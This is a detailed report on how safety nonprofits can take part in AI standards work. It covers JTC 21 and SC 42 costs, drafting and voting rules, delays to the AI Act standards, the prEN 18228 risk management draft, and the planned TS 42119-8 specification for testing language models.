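The code of conduct for European experts requires them to "work for the net benefit of the European community". Pouget and colleagues explain that this may mean setting aside the preferences of whoever pays their salary, travel and fees. A nonprofit that sends an expert to JTC 21 should therefore not treat that person as its delegate. The expert can still argue for stricter testing on the grounds that it would benefit Europeans. Company employees have the same duty, but the rule will not settle many arguments, because people on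 both sides can sincerely believe their position is better for Europe.

### Hours, travel and pay

ITU's 2025 governance report states that staff from big technology companies spend up to 80 hours a week on standards work. It cites Roberts and Ziosi, who did not measure anyone's hours but got the figure from one anonymous interviewee. That person contrasted well-paid people "spending 80 hours a week in standardisation" with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Since 80 hours is about two full-time jobs, the remark is better evidence of how unequal the process feels than of actual working hours.

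The inequality itself is better supported. Several other interviewees said that certain established technology companies had significant influence, and *Regulatory Markets* (2023) notes that large companies can afford full-time standards staff far more easily than small businesses or nonprofits. But interviewees described OpenAI and several other leading AI developers as largely absent, because they had no tradition of standards work and little incentive to learn it.

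By default, CEN and CENELEC do not reimburse their unpaid experts for travel. Roberts and Ziosi found few grants for academics and participants from poorer countries, and recommended small, continuing ones. Irregular attendance also slows committees. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that many participants could not take part consistently, so new members joined and reopened questions the group had nearly settled. JTC 21's secretariat says that many of the committee's experts are new to drafting standards, and it has asked national bodies to support them.

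### Fees and a sample budget

In the United States, INCITS charged $2,275 per technical committee in 2024, which included access to the related international work. For that price, an organisation can name one main representative and any number of alternates, according to INCITS's *Membership Info*. The AI committee's fee may have changed since 2024. A different committee charges nonprofits $2,500 and companies with revenue above $10 million $8,500, and any organisation can apply to it for a waiver, according to INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees*.

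DIN charges per expert. The basic contribution is 1,320 euros a year plus 7 percent VAT, and an expert with four committee seats pays 2,640 euros, according to DIN's *Angepasstes Finanzierungsmodell* (2024). A small organisation can pay less by joining DIN. Membership cost 400 euros in 2025 for an organisation with two to ten staff, and it covers the basic contribution for one expert in two committees.

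Members may also need to buy standards. *Regulatory Markets* reports that all 14 AI standards ISO had produced by summer 2022 cost about $2,500 to buy. DIN's contribution covers the standards in a committee's own field.

Suppose a two-person nonprofit in Germany wants both people on the national AI committee so they can follow SC 42 and JTC 21. The budget assumes DIN's ordinary 2025 prices and that the nonprofit cannot reclaim VAT.

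| Item | Basis | Euros a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DIN membership, including the first person's contribution | 2025 price | 400 |
| The second person's contribution | 1,320 euros plus VAT | 1,412 |
| Standards from other fields | Assumed | 500 |
| Travel | Assumed: two meetings each, at 1,200 euros a trip | 4,800 |
| Working time | Assumed: five hours a week each for 46 weeks, at 50 euros an hour | 23,000 |
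| Total | | 30,112 |

Working time makes up about three-quarters of the total and DIN's charges about 6 percent, so a grant that paid only the fees would not help much. Holding four seats each instead of two would add about 2,800 euros. Extra working time would add far more. If one of the two people worked on standards for 20 hours a week instead of five, the total would rise to about 64,600 euros. Even on the cheaper budget, if the estimate of 18 months to learn the process is right, the nonprofit would spend about 45,000 euros before either person felt comfortable in meetings.

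## Getting text into a draft standard

A committee member has about six ways to change a document. Some take a few hours and others take years, and most stop working long before publication. For international standards, the ISO/IEC Directives govern these methods, and a new edition took effect on 5 October 2026. According to ISO (2026), it replaces several older rulebooks, including the supplement for JTC 1, the parent of SC 42, so guides written before then may be out of date.

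### Six ways to change a document

| Method | What it costs | When it stops working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposing a new standard | A written case, at least an outline, a candidate for project leader, and several countries willing to send experts | When the committee approves the project's scope |
| Writing a contribution before the first draft | Days or weeks of drafting | When the working group settles the structure |
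| Serving as project editor | Regular work, often for two or three years, and neutrality | When the final text goes to a vote |
| Filing a comment with replacement text | A few hours, plus the agreement of a national committee | When the enquiry closes |
| Building support in several national committees | Many conversations, and compromises on wording | At the final vote, when it can only help pass or block the whole text |
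| Sustaining an objection | The patience of the rest of the group | When the draft goes out for a national vote |

An individual cannot propose an international standard alone. The proposal usually comes from a national standards body, another committee or an organisation with "category A" liaison status. The proposer nominates the project leader and should supply a first draft if possible. This step shapes the standard more than any later one, because the outline largely decides what the clauses will cover. Expanding the scope later requires a two-thirds vote of the participating members. For the AI Act standards, the Commission has already fixed the subjects in its request.

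Contributing text takes less work before the first draft than after it, and a working group with an empty outline has good reason to use whatever someone has already written. Even a researcher without a seat may be heard at this stage, because the convenor, who runs the working group, can invite a guest to up to two meetings. In Europe, contributors give CEN and CENELEC the right to use their text free of charge. Contributors can still use the text themselves as long as this does not harm the use of the standard, so a nonprofit can usually publish its own guide and offer the same text to a committee.

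A project editor has to follow the group's instructions and cannot add a clause the group has not agreed to. But an instruction may be as loose as "say more about severe harm", in which case the editor drafts the wording that the rest of the group responds to.

A comment should give the exact replacement wording. The ISO/IEC Directives require committees to respond to every comment, but a committee can easily reject a complaint that proposes no new text. The best time to comment is the committee stage. If the chair skips that stage, most national committees will first see the complete draft at enquiry, which is also their last good chance to change it.

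Support from a second country is very useful because any two participating members can force a discussion of an international draft. They can do this by disagreeing within eight weeks when the secretariat proposes to send the draft onward without a meeting, or after the enquiry by disagreeing with the chair's decision on what happens next. In Europe, CEN-CENELEC (2026) prohibits formal discussion of a document at official meetings while it is out for a vote, and members may not circulate their positions through the official IT tools, so allies should agree on their wording before the vote opens.

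A sustained objection gets a hearing but is not a veto, and it has no role in the national votes. In Europe, if the chair doubts that there is consensus, the committee can decide by a majority of national members and record the opposition. A long dispute can also end the project, which may suit a company that wants no rule at all. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage by six months before its 36-month limit, unless it gets an extension.

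### Counting the votes

At both the enquiry stage and the final vote, an ISO/IEC draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The second count includes national bodies that take no active part in the committee. If participating members vote 17 to 7, the draft fails on their votes alone because 29 percent are against. If six other national bodies also vote in favour, only 7 of 30 votes, or 23 percent, are against, and the draft passes.

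A national body cannot make a yes vote conditional on a change to the draft. If it wants the change badly enough, it has to vote no and give technical reasons.

European votes also depend on the size of each country. CEN requires 55 percent of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65 percent of the voting countries' total population. CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes cast and 71 percent of the weighted votes, with each country holding between 3 and 29. For standards that the Commission has requested, both organisations count the votes twice, first for all 34 members and then for only the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), which the rules call "Blue-type" members. The voting clause has no separate test for a joint committee such as JTC 21, so a participant should ask the secretariat whether CEN's or CENELEC's test will apply.

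Suppose all 34 members vote on a requested standard, and only Germany, France and Austria vote against it.

| Count | Members in favour | Share of population or weighted votes in favour | Share needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEN, all members | 31 of 34 | 74.3% | 65% | Pass |
| CEN, EEA members | 26 of 29 | 64.7% | 65% | Fail |
| CENELEC, all members | 31 of 34 | 83.5% | 71% | Pass |
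| CENELEC, EEA members | 26 of 29 | 79.6% | 71% | Pass |

Under CEN's test, the draft would pass if only Germany and France voted against it, because the EEA count would be 66.7 percent in favour. Adding Austria's nine million people to the opposition would block it. Under CENELEC's test, the three countries would also need Italy to block it.

When the full membership approves a draft but the EEA members do not, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* treats the result as pending. At the enquiry stage, the committee discusses the disagreement along with the comments and can wait for the formal vote. After a formal vote, the committee advises the Technical Board, which oversees the technical work. If the board cannot reach consensus, its EEA members decide by weighted vote.

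These rules limit what a British national committee can do, because the United Kingdom belongs to CEN and CENELEC but not to the EEA. The committee cannot block a requested standard that the EEA members approve, and its vote in favour can at most help turn a rejection into further discussion. British experts can still draft and comment, but they need allies in EEA countries for a threat to vote no to be effective.

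### Requirement words and annexes

The force of a sentence depends on its verb. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. CEN and CENELEC use a modified version of the ISO/IEC drafting rules, according to their *Internal Regulations* (2022), so a contributor can expect much the same conventions in both systems.

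Each part of a standard is either normative, meaning users must follow it to claim conformity, or informative, meaning it only helps the reader. Notes are informative. An annex can be either, and is labeled as one or the other in its heading.

A harmonised standard also has a "Z annex", which matches its requirements to particular provisions of the law. Anyone who gets a requirement (a "shall") into a European draft should check that this annex links it to the right article. Without that link, a company may still have to follow the clause to meet the standard, but the clause will do little to support the presumption of conformity.

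### An invented comment, from filing to resolution

The draft, countries, clause numbers and quoted wording in this example are invented. They do not describe JTC 21's real draft on risk management.

Clause 6.3 of a European draft reads: "The provider shall establish criteria for judging whether residual risk is acceptable." Clause 6.2 already contains separate scales for the severity and probability of harm. During the enquiry, Country A's national committee files this comment.

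| Number | Clause | Type | Comment | Proposed change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-47 | 6.3 | Technical | A provider can accept any harm, however severe, by estimating that it is improbable. Such estimates are unreliable for new AI systems. | Add: "The provider shall state, before testing begins, the maximum severity of harm it will accept, using the scale in 6.2. The provider shall not release a system with a residual risk above that severity." |

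Other countries have sent the working group comments that oppose Country A's. Country B points out that almost any medical system could contribute to a death, so a limit based on severity alone might keep useful products off the market. The objection is serious, and Country A probably has to compromise.

Country C wants standards for particular sectors to set the limits. Bisconti and Galisai argue for a similar division, because an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Country A can reply that its text sets no common limit, since each provider would set its own. It can also cite their paper in support, because they accept that the likelihood of hazards is hard to estimate for new models.

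Country D says that the AI Act contains no such duty and accuses Country A of trying to rewrite the law. In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben (2025), lists attempts to renegotiate the Act through standards among the committee's risks. Country A's best answer is that Article 9 already requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and that its own text makes the provider write down how it reached that judgement.

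The other countries then suggest weaker versions.

| Version | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- |
| Original: the provider "shall state" a maximum and "shall not release" a system above it | Whether the statement exists, whether it came before testing, and whether the assessed risks stay below it |
| "Shall state" a maximum, with no rule on release | Whether the statement exists and when the provider wrote it |
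| "Shall consider severity and probability" | Whether there is some record that the provider considered both |
| "Should state" a maximum | Whether the provider followed the advice, but it can conform without doing so |
| A note saying that criteria "can include" a maximum | Nothing the provider has to do |
| An informative annex with a sample statement | Nothing the provider has to do, though a customer could put the sample in a contract |
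| Leaving the matter to sector standards | Nothing until someone writes them |

The group accepts the comment "in modified form". The new text reads: "The provider shall state, before testing begins, the maximum severity of harm it will accept at each level of probability in 6.2, and shall record its reasons. The provider should not release a system with a residual risk outside these limits." An informative annex gives an example.

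Country A has gained something an auditor can ask for, a dated document with an entry for each level of probability. But a provider can exceed its own limits, release the system anyway and still conform, because the second sentence now uses "should" instead of "shall". Country A would have done better to accept the probability levels early and concentrate on keeping "shall" in that sentence.

Even the original text had a gap, because a provider could set its maximum at the top of the scale. An auditor could confirm that the statement existed but could not fail the provider for setting the maximum recklessly high. Closing the gap would require either a common maximum, which Country C would oppose, or a duty to show the statement to someone who could object, such as a regulator or customer.

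Accepting comment A-47 also adds an eight-week formal vote to the schedule, plus the time needed to prepare the text. Under the ordinary CEN-CENELEC rules, a committee can skip that vote only if the enquiry result is positive and it has accepted no technical changes. A committee that is behind schedule therefore has a reason to refuse such comments, although Hallensleben notes that the AI Act standards have had some procedural exceptions. At the formal vote, Country A can only approve, reject or abstain. CEN-CENELEC keep any further technical comments for the next review.

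### How contributions fail

Many good ideas are proposed too late to get into a draft. Comment A-47 was easy to insert because clause 6.2 already had a severity scale. Without one, Country A would have had to propose the scale, its definitions and probably changes to several other clauses. According to Hallensleben, JTC 21 has about 200 experts from some 25 countries, and over 1,000 more work at national level. A group that size will not readily reopen the structure of a draft. The ISO/IEC Directives also discourage delegations from raising substantial points for the first time at a meeting, because other delegations cannot consult their national committees before responding.

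A requirement moved to an annex remains a requirement only if the annex is normative. In an informative annex it becomes advice, although the unchanged wording can make the move look like a harmless compromise. Its author should count it as advice when reporting to a funder.

Sometimes a group drops contested material to save the consensus on everything else. This is more likely if the enquiry goes badly, since Pouget and colleagues note that very negative feedback can lead to a rewrite of large parts of the draft and a second enquiry. If the second enquiry shows that consensus is out of reach, CEN and CENELEC don't allow a third, and the committee has to abandon the project or consider publishing a different type of document, such as a Technical Specification. Country A should therefore decide in advance whether it would rather have a weak clause 6.3 or none, and should consider that some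 participants think having no rule is safer than having a bad one.

Vocabulary causes less dramatic failures. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That effect can be good or bad, and the objectives may be the company's own. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and the AI Act's definition is similar. A safety researcher who writes "the provider shall reduce risk" into a draft based on ISO 31000 may therefore produce a clause that a company can satisfy by protecting its revenue. Many committee members will not know terms from AI safety research, such as "loss of control", and an editor may replace them with a familiar term that means something else. It is safer to start from the definitions the draft already uses and propose a new one only where none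 of them fits.

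## Safety nonprofits in the European standards for the AI Act

James Gealy of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, is one of the project leaders of the European standard on AI risk management. JTC 21 is writing this standard to support Article 9 of the AI Act. The draft went out for enquiry in May 2026, about 15 months late, and JTC 21 does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

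### How the deadline moved

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. JTC 21 held its first meeting that June, expecting a request for standards to follow. The request came on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. The final text of the Act did not appear until July 2024, so for more than a year the experts were preparing standards for a law that could still change.

Pouget and colleagues write that standards bodies usually accept such requests even if they doubt they can meet the deadline. According to DIN, the German standards body, the risk management project started on 9 April 2024, less than 13 months before the deadline. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, so the project probably never had enough time.

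The table shows how the expected completion date for the standards moved. Every row except the last comes from the timeline that Pouget and colleagues compiled.

| When | Who gave the date | Expected completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | The Commission, in its request | 30 April 2025 |
| August 2024 | JTC 21's chair | End of 2025 |
| November 2024 | JTC 21's chair | Late 2025 or early 2026 |
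| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | During 2025, with some standards in 2026 |
| May 2025 | Press reports of an internal JTC 21 timeline | Most standards shortly after 2 August 2026, full coverage much later |
| June 2025 | The Commission, in its amended request | 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC | Last quarter of 2026 |

The Commission's amended request of June 2025 set an unrealistic deadline of the end of August. CEN and CENELEC had already told the press that some of the work would run into 2026. They missed both deadlines, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Missing the first had no automatic consequences, because the request stayed in force.

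European standards bodies have often been late. Pouget and colleagues mention similar delays with the standards for medical devices and radio equipment. As a fallback, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to issue "common specifications" as official interim guidance. As of July 2025 it had not publicly indicated that it would do so, and the EU later changed the dates in the Act instead.

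### The emergency measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on two exceptions to the normal procedure, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote on a standard if its enquiry had a positive result.

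A whole working group normally settles the text of a standard. Under the first measure, a small group would instead complete each draft and then send it to the working group "for information and final comments". Only experts already active in JTC 21 could join the small group, so a researcher who arrived in late 2025 could not. The statement does not name the group's members or the six drafts. The risk management draft, by then eight months overdue for enquiry, may well have been one of the six.

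The second measure made enquiry comments less valuable. If JTC 21 skips the formal vote, it deals with the comments in the next edition, which it has promised to start preparing immediately after publication. A comment like the invented A-47 could persuade every expert and still not change the first edition. A national body that thought the change was urgent would have to vote against the whole draft at enquiry and hope that enough others did the same.

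CEN and CENELEC said the measures were temporary and that they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and other groups under EU law. They also pointed out, correctly, that the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders, but commenting is of limited use if nobody has to act on the comments until the next edition.

### EN 18286, the first standard to gain legal effect

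CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. The standard specifies how AI providers in any sector should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. Article 17 of the Act requires such a system to include written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents.

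In some fields the Commission hires consultants to assess whether a standard satisfies its request, but for the AI Act it makes this assessment itself and also gives the committee preliminary assessments of drafts. It cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal through an implementing decision, and the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, three months after its adoption. A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to conform with Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

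As of October 2026 it was the only cited standard, and the rest of the batch was still in development. A company could therefore rely on a cited standard for its management procedures, but not for judging whether its product was too dangerous to sell.

### The law waited too

The late standards also affected the law. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The European Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and is dated 8 July 2026.

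| High-risk systems | Examples | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed by use in Annex III of the Act | Recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of products under existing EU safety law (Annex I) | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the law's recitals attribute the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. JTC 21's slow progress therefore helped put off legal duties for everyone, by 16 months for the first group and a year for the second.

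Fixed dates are better for committee members who want strict standards. Under the Commission's proposal, a further delay in JTC 21 might also have delayed the law, so a company that wanted no rules would have had a reason to drag out every disagreement. Now the duties start whether or not the standards exist, so companies that want a presumption of conformity by then have a reason to get the standards finished.

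The postponement has a lasting drawback because more high-risk systems can go on sale before the rules apply. A system already on the market at that point comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although separate rules cover systems for public authorities. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in early 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years.

### What the risk management draft requires

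The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is 71 pages long. The free preview, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), includes the table of contents, the scope and many of the definitions. The detailed requirements are in the paid version, which DIN sells from 173.40 euros.

The most important choice is in the scope, where providers must set objective criteria in advance for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This partly answers the question of what risk is acceptable, which the Act leaves open.

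The table of contents shows the order of the work. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants.

1. Management adopts a policy for setting the criteria, and the company then sets them. One criterion might be the largest gap it will tolerate between the rejection rates of equally qualified men and women.
2. The company identifies what could go wrong, both in the intended use and in misuse it can reasonably foresee. An employer might, for example, use the scores to decide which existing staff to dismiss.
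3. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the result with its criteria.
4. It tests the system according to a written plan, which may include tests in real workplaces.
5. It reduces the risks, following a "hierarchy of risk control". In product safety, such a hierarchy normally puts safer design ahead of protective measures, and leaves warnings to the user until last.
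6. It evaluates each remaining risk, and then all of them together.
7. It collects information after the sale and acts on what it learns.

One company might set the largest tolerable gap at 2 percentage points and another at 8. The standard would not rule out either limit, though the clauses on setting criteria might make the higher one harder to justify. An auditor would have documents to check at every step, but a weak limit could still pass the audit, as with the final version of the invented comment A-47.

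In the draft standard prEN 18228, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and the scope excludes using the document to manage risks that organisations themselves face. This avoids a problem with ISO 31000, under which a company could manage risk by protecting its revenue. The draft mentions ISO 31000 only in an informative annex.

Several definitions matter to people worried about severe harm. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" can be intentional, so a provider cannot ignore an attack merely because it is deliberate. The term also covers interactions with other AI systems. Damage to critical infrastructure, property or the environment counts if it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The table of contents has no separate heading for catastrophic harm, so a provider would have to treat it as an ordinary risk with very high severity.

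The definition of "state of the art" is less helpful to researchers. It refers to what the field currently and generally accepts as good practice, and a note adds that this does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". Because the AI Act ties judgements of acceptable risk to the state of the art, a provider could cite the note to justify ignoring a new way of detecting dangerous behaviour until most of the industry had accepted it. The rule is sensible in that a company cannot reasonably adopt the method in every promising paper, but much of the work on advanced AI is too recent to qualify.

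The examples of hazards and harms, the advice on fundamental rights, and the material on evidence for setting criteria are in an informative annex, which cannot contain requirements. JTC 21 is preparing a separate checklist for AI risk management, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. The checklist will be a Technical Report, so it cannot contain requirements either.

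### The enquiry on the draft

The draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, and the original due date was 12 February 2025, according to iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry *AI Risk Management*. JTC 21 also sent its cybersecurity draft to enquiry on 7 May 2026 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*), so small national committees had at least two long technical documents to review at once.

National consultations ran on different schedules. The Swedish body SIS (2026) took comments until 1 July and its Finnish counterpart SFS (2026) until 9 July. In Germany, DIN first published the draft in English only. It then issued a German and English version, which was open for comment from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). An outsider who missed the Swedish deadline could still comment in Germany four months later.

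CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the enquiry as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the national bodies approved the draft, how many comments they sent, or whether JTC 21 will skip the formal vote.

The catalogue gave a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027, which would miss the boards' target by one quarter. Such forecasts can be far off. When EN 18286 went to enquiry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* listed expected publication at the end of January 2027, but the standard appeared six months earlier. At the pace of EN 18286, the risk management standard would be adopted roughly between mid-January and the start of May 2027, depending on whether the time is counted from the opening of the enquiry or the end of the German consultation.

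If JTC 21 publishes at the end of March and the Commission again takes three months to cite the standard, companies will have about five months before the first high-risk duties apply. Pouget and colleagues thought providers should ideally have about a year to prepare. Sending the draft back for major changes, including changes won by a campaign to strengthen it, would leave companies even less time.

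### SaferAI, the AI Standards Lab and others

AI Standards Hub's profile *James Gealy* lists Gealy as co-project leader of the risk management standard at JTC 21. He also edits an international document on testing advanced language models. A second profile, *James Gealy* on the OECD's AI website, describes him as SaferAI's head of standardisation and specifically mentions the risk management standard.

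Before this work, he spent 15 years in the American and European space industries, where he trained satellite operators and helped test and launch spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station. This background fits the draft, which applies established product safety methods to AI. Nonprofits hiring for standards work may therefore want to consider engineers from other safety-critical industries as well as machine-learning researchers.

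Gealy shares responsibility for the project. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* lists Christian Grafenauer and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug as convenors in connection with the same draft. StandICT.eu is an EU-funded project that gives European experts fellowships for standards work, so it could also fund someone who wants to take part.

The AI Standards Lab's role is less well documented. Its standards expert, Koen Holtman, and Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute helped write the 2025 update of *Standard Setting*, the guide by Pouget and colleagues. The guide shows detailed knowledge of JTC 21, but it does not list an office there for either of them or connect them to any clause. Their documented contribution is the guide, which helps outsiders follow an opaque process. Separately from any committee seat, the lab has also compiled a catalogue of AI risks for standards writers.

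### What can be traced to the participants

No public source connects a particular sentence of prEN 18228 to SaferAI. Gealy's two profiles describe his role without attributing any wording to him. He may have had little influence on the substance, or confidentiality rules may prevent him from describing it. A project leader has to carry out the group's decisions, so the title alone would not show that he agreed with the text.

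The preview helps narrow down what JTC 21 could have added, because it marks where definitions depart from their sources. The AI Act's own definition of foreseeable misuse already covers interaction with other AI systems, so that part did not originate with the committee. The note that misuse can be intentional is an addition, and a useful one for safety researchers, but any of the experts could have proposed it.

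The choice to require criteria without setting levels comes from an even older source, ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices. The wording there is nearly the same, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers". The draft also takes its definition of a "risk management file" from ISO 14971. The central rule therefore existed before SaferAI joined the project. Gealy and his colleagues may still have had to defend it, perhaps against experts who wanted something closer to ISO 31000, but only someone who attended the meetings would know.

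Other participants have made broader claims. ANEC, the European consumer organisation, has "contributed to the standard from the beginning" and argued for clear requirements and stronger consumer protection in EN 18286, according to a statement in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). CEN and CENELEC published the statement themselves, so it is good evidence that ANEC took part, but it identifies no clause that changed as a result.

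The small drafting group makes it even harder to assign credit. If that group finished the risk management draft, a few experts may have settled the most important wording, and a SaferAI employee's influence would have depended heavily on whether he was one of them. A funder could reasonably ask SaferAI whether Gealy was in the group before drawing conclusions from his title.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about how the Commission handled transparency and inclusiveness in the development of the AI standards. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency around the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If this leads to the release of drafts or comments,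 outsiders may be able to compare what safety researchers proposed with what the committee accepted.

### No request yet for general-purpose models

These standards all concern high-risk AI systems, so they cover a general-purpose model only when someone builds it into such a system. For example, a company that uses a large language model in its recruitment software would follow prEN 18228 to assess the risks of that software, including foreseeable misuse. It would need to consider the model's ability to help someone attack a power grid only if people could plausibly use the recruitment software for that.

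The draft applies to AI systems, so it is not a standard for frontier models, even though its definition of "provider" mentions general-purpose models in wording taken from the Act.

The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission wants to test the GPAI Code of Practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models.

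The first standard for high-risk systems is ready more than a year before the duties for those systems apply. Providers of general-purpose models, by contrast, have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, but they have no harmonised standard to follow and JTC 21 has no mandate to write one.

Waiting has some advantages, because the methods for evaluating frontier models are changing quickly and a code is easier to revise than a standard. But it would also delay the standards. The Commission's first request took almost 41 months to produce one cited standard. If a request for general-purpose models went out in January 2027 and took as long, the first citation would come in mid-2030. JTC 21's experience and the existing text of the code might shorten the process considerably.

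A safety nonprofit can try to influence a standard before drafting begins. The Commission consults standards bodies and other stakeholders on a draft request before adopting it, and the request sets out which subjects the standards must cover. For the first batch of standards, the Commission released a draft request in May 2022, a year before the final version. An organisation that wants a future standard to cover dangerous capabilities could argue for this during the consultation, before it has anyone on the committee.

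## International standards for testing and managing advanced models

JTC 21 must wait for the Commission before writing a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, but SC 42 can start a project whenever enough of its own members agree. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) reports 49 participating members, more than 800 experts and 61 active projects. Little of this work concerns catastrophic risk. One working group's long-term plan includes a "potential AGI related topic", at least five years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. The working group deals with computational methods, so the topic may have little to do with safety.

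Two newer efforts come closer: a specification for testing language models and a preliminary item on AI safety. James Gealy of SaferAI has a leading role in both. Developers are also asking for such work. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that frontier AI needs common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

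### A specification for testing language models

ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 will cover generative AI systems that answer text prompts with text, such as chatbots and code generators. As a Technical Specification, it can contain requirements. The British standards body BSI's consultation on the proposal, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, describes definitions, requirements and guidance for assessing the quality of these systems, including their safety. The specification will also explain how to interpret and record the results.

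The specification is meant to explain the strengths and limits of two main testing methods, benchmarking and red teaming, and how they fit together. A benchmark scores every model against criteria fixed in advance, so testers can compare the scores. Red-teamers change their prompts in response to the model's answers and can find faults that nobody thought to list.

The proposal rules out numerical minimums, such as a minimum number of prompts a tester must try. One laboratory could use 50 prompts and another 5,000, and both might conform, depending on how strictly the final text describes adequate coverage. The red-teaming material covers only attacks made through prompts, so it leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. A companion document, Part 7, gives guidance on red-teaming any type of AI system, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a catalogue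 entry from Serbia's standards body, ISS.

The proposal names mostly everyday risks, such as false statements, toxic language, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It mentions misuse but not biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Testers could use the same methods to look for those dangers, but the proposal would not require them to. Its focus on text also makes it a poor fit for AI agents, which can cause harm by operating other software.

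Work on TS 42119-8 began on 12 September 2025, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a newly registered project, with a working group draft but no committee draft. An ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 proposal form for another Technical Specification allowed a year between the committee draft and publication. On that schedule, TS 42119-8 would appear in mid-2027 at the earliest. The committee's 2025 business plan uses the same number for a different future document, on systems that keep learning.

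### What MLCommons and governments contribute

The engineering consortium MLCommons says it is contributing to TS 42119-8 and to ISO/IEC 42003, which will explain how to implement ISO/IEC 42001. It also reports that Parts 2 and 3 of the testing series cite its benchmarks. This claim is easier to verify than most claims of influence, because anyone with the published documents can check. But the two parts cite the benchmarks as examples, so a company can conform without using them.

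MLCommons also stands to benefit if its own methods become the norm. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, counts how many of a model's answers break a set of guidelines. According to MLCommons, version 1.0 compares that count with the results of several small, openly available reference models. A good grade therefore means that a model does well compared with the reference models, and a regulator cannot tell from it how likely the model is to contribute to a disaster.

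Singapore's government is the most visible backer of TS 42119-8. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says that Singapore proposed the document and that it builds on the country's AI Verify toolkit and its starter kit for testing language model applications. The announcement came in April 2026, while Singapore was hosting SC 42's plenary meeting and seven months after the project began.

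The proposal draws on the work of government AI safety institutes. It cites two joint testing exercises by their international network, from November 2024 and February 2025, and a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute. It also mentions Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing software. These citations do not show that institute staff wrote any of the draft. Fort proposed a larger role for the institutes, as advisers.

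### The preliminary item on AI safety

Gealy also leads a new preliminary work item called "Safety of AI models, systems and applications", according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), an introduction to a May 2026 podcast interview with him. The work item's title is promising because it includes models as well as finished products. SC 42 does not appear to have published a scope, so it is unclear whether the item covers catastrophic risk or what a resulting standard would require.

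The item commits SC 42 to exploring the subject but not to publishing anything. A project would still need a formal proposal and a vote by the national bodies, and the item lapses if nobody makes a proposal in time.

Naming a leader for a proposed project does not guarantee its approval either. At a meeting in October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) supported a Korean expert as editor of another proposed project, over objections from Germany and the United Kingdom, but the project still needed approval.

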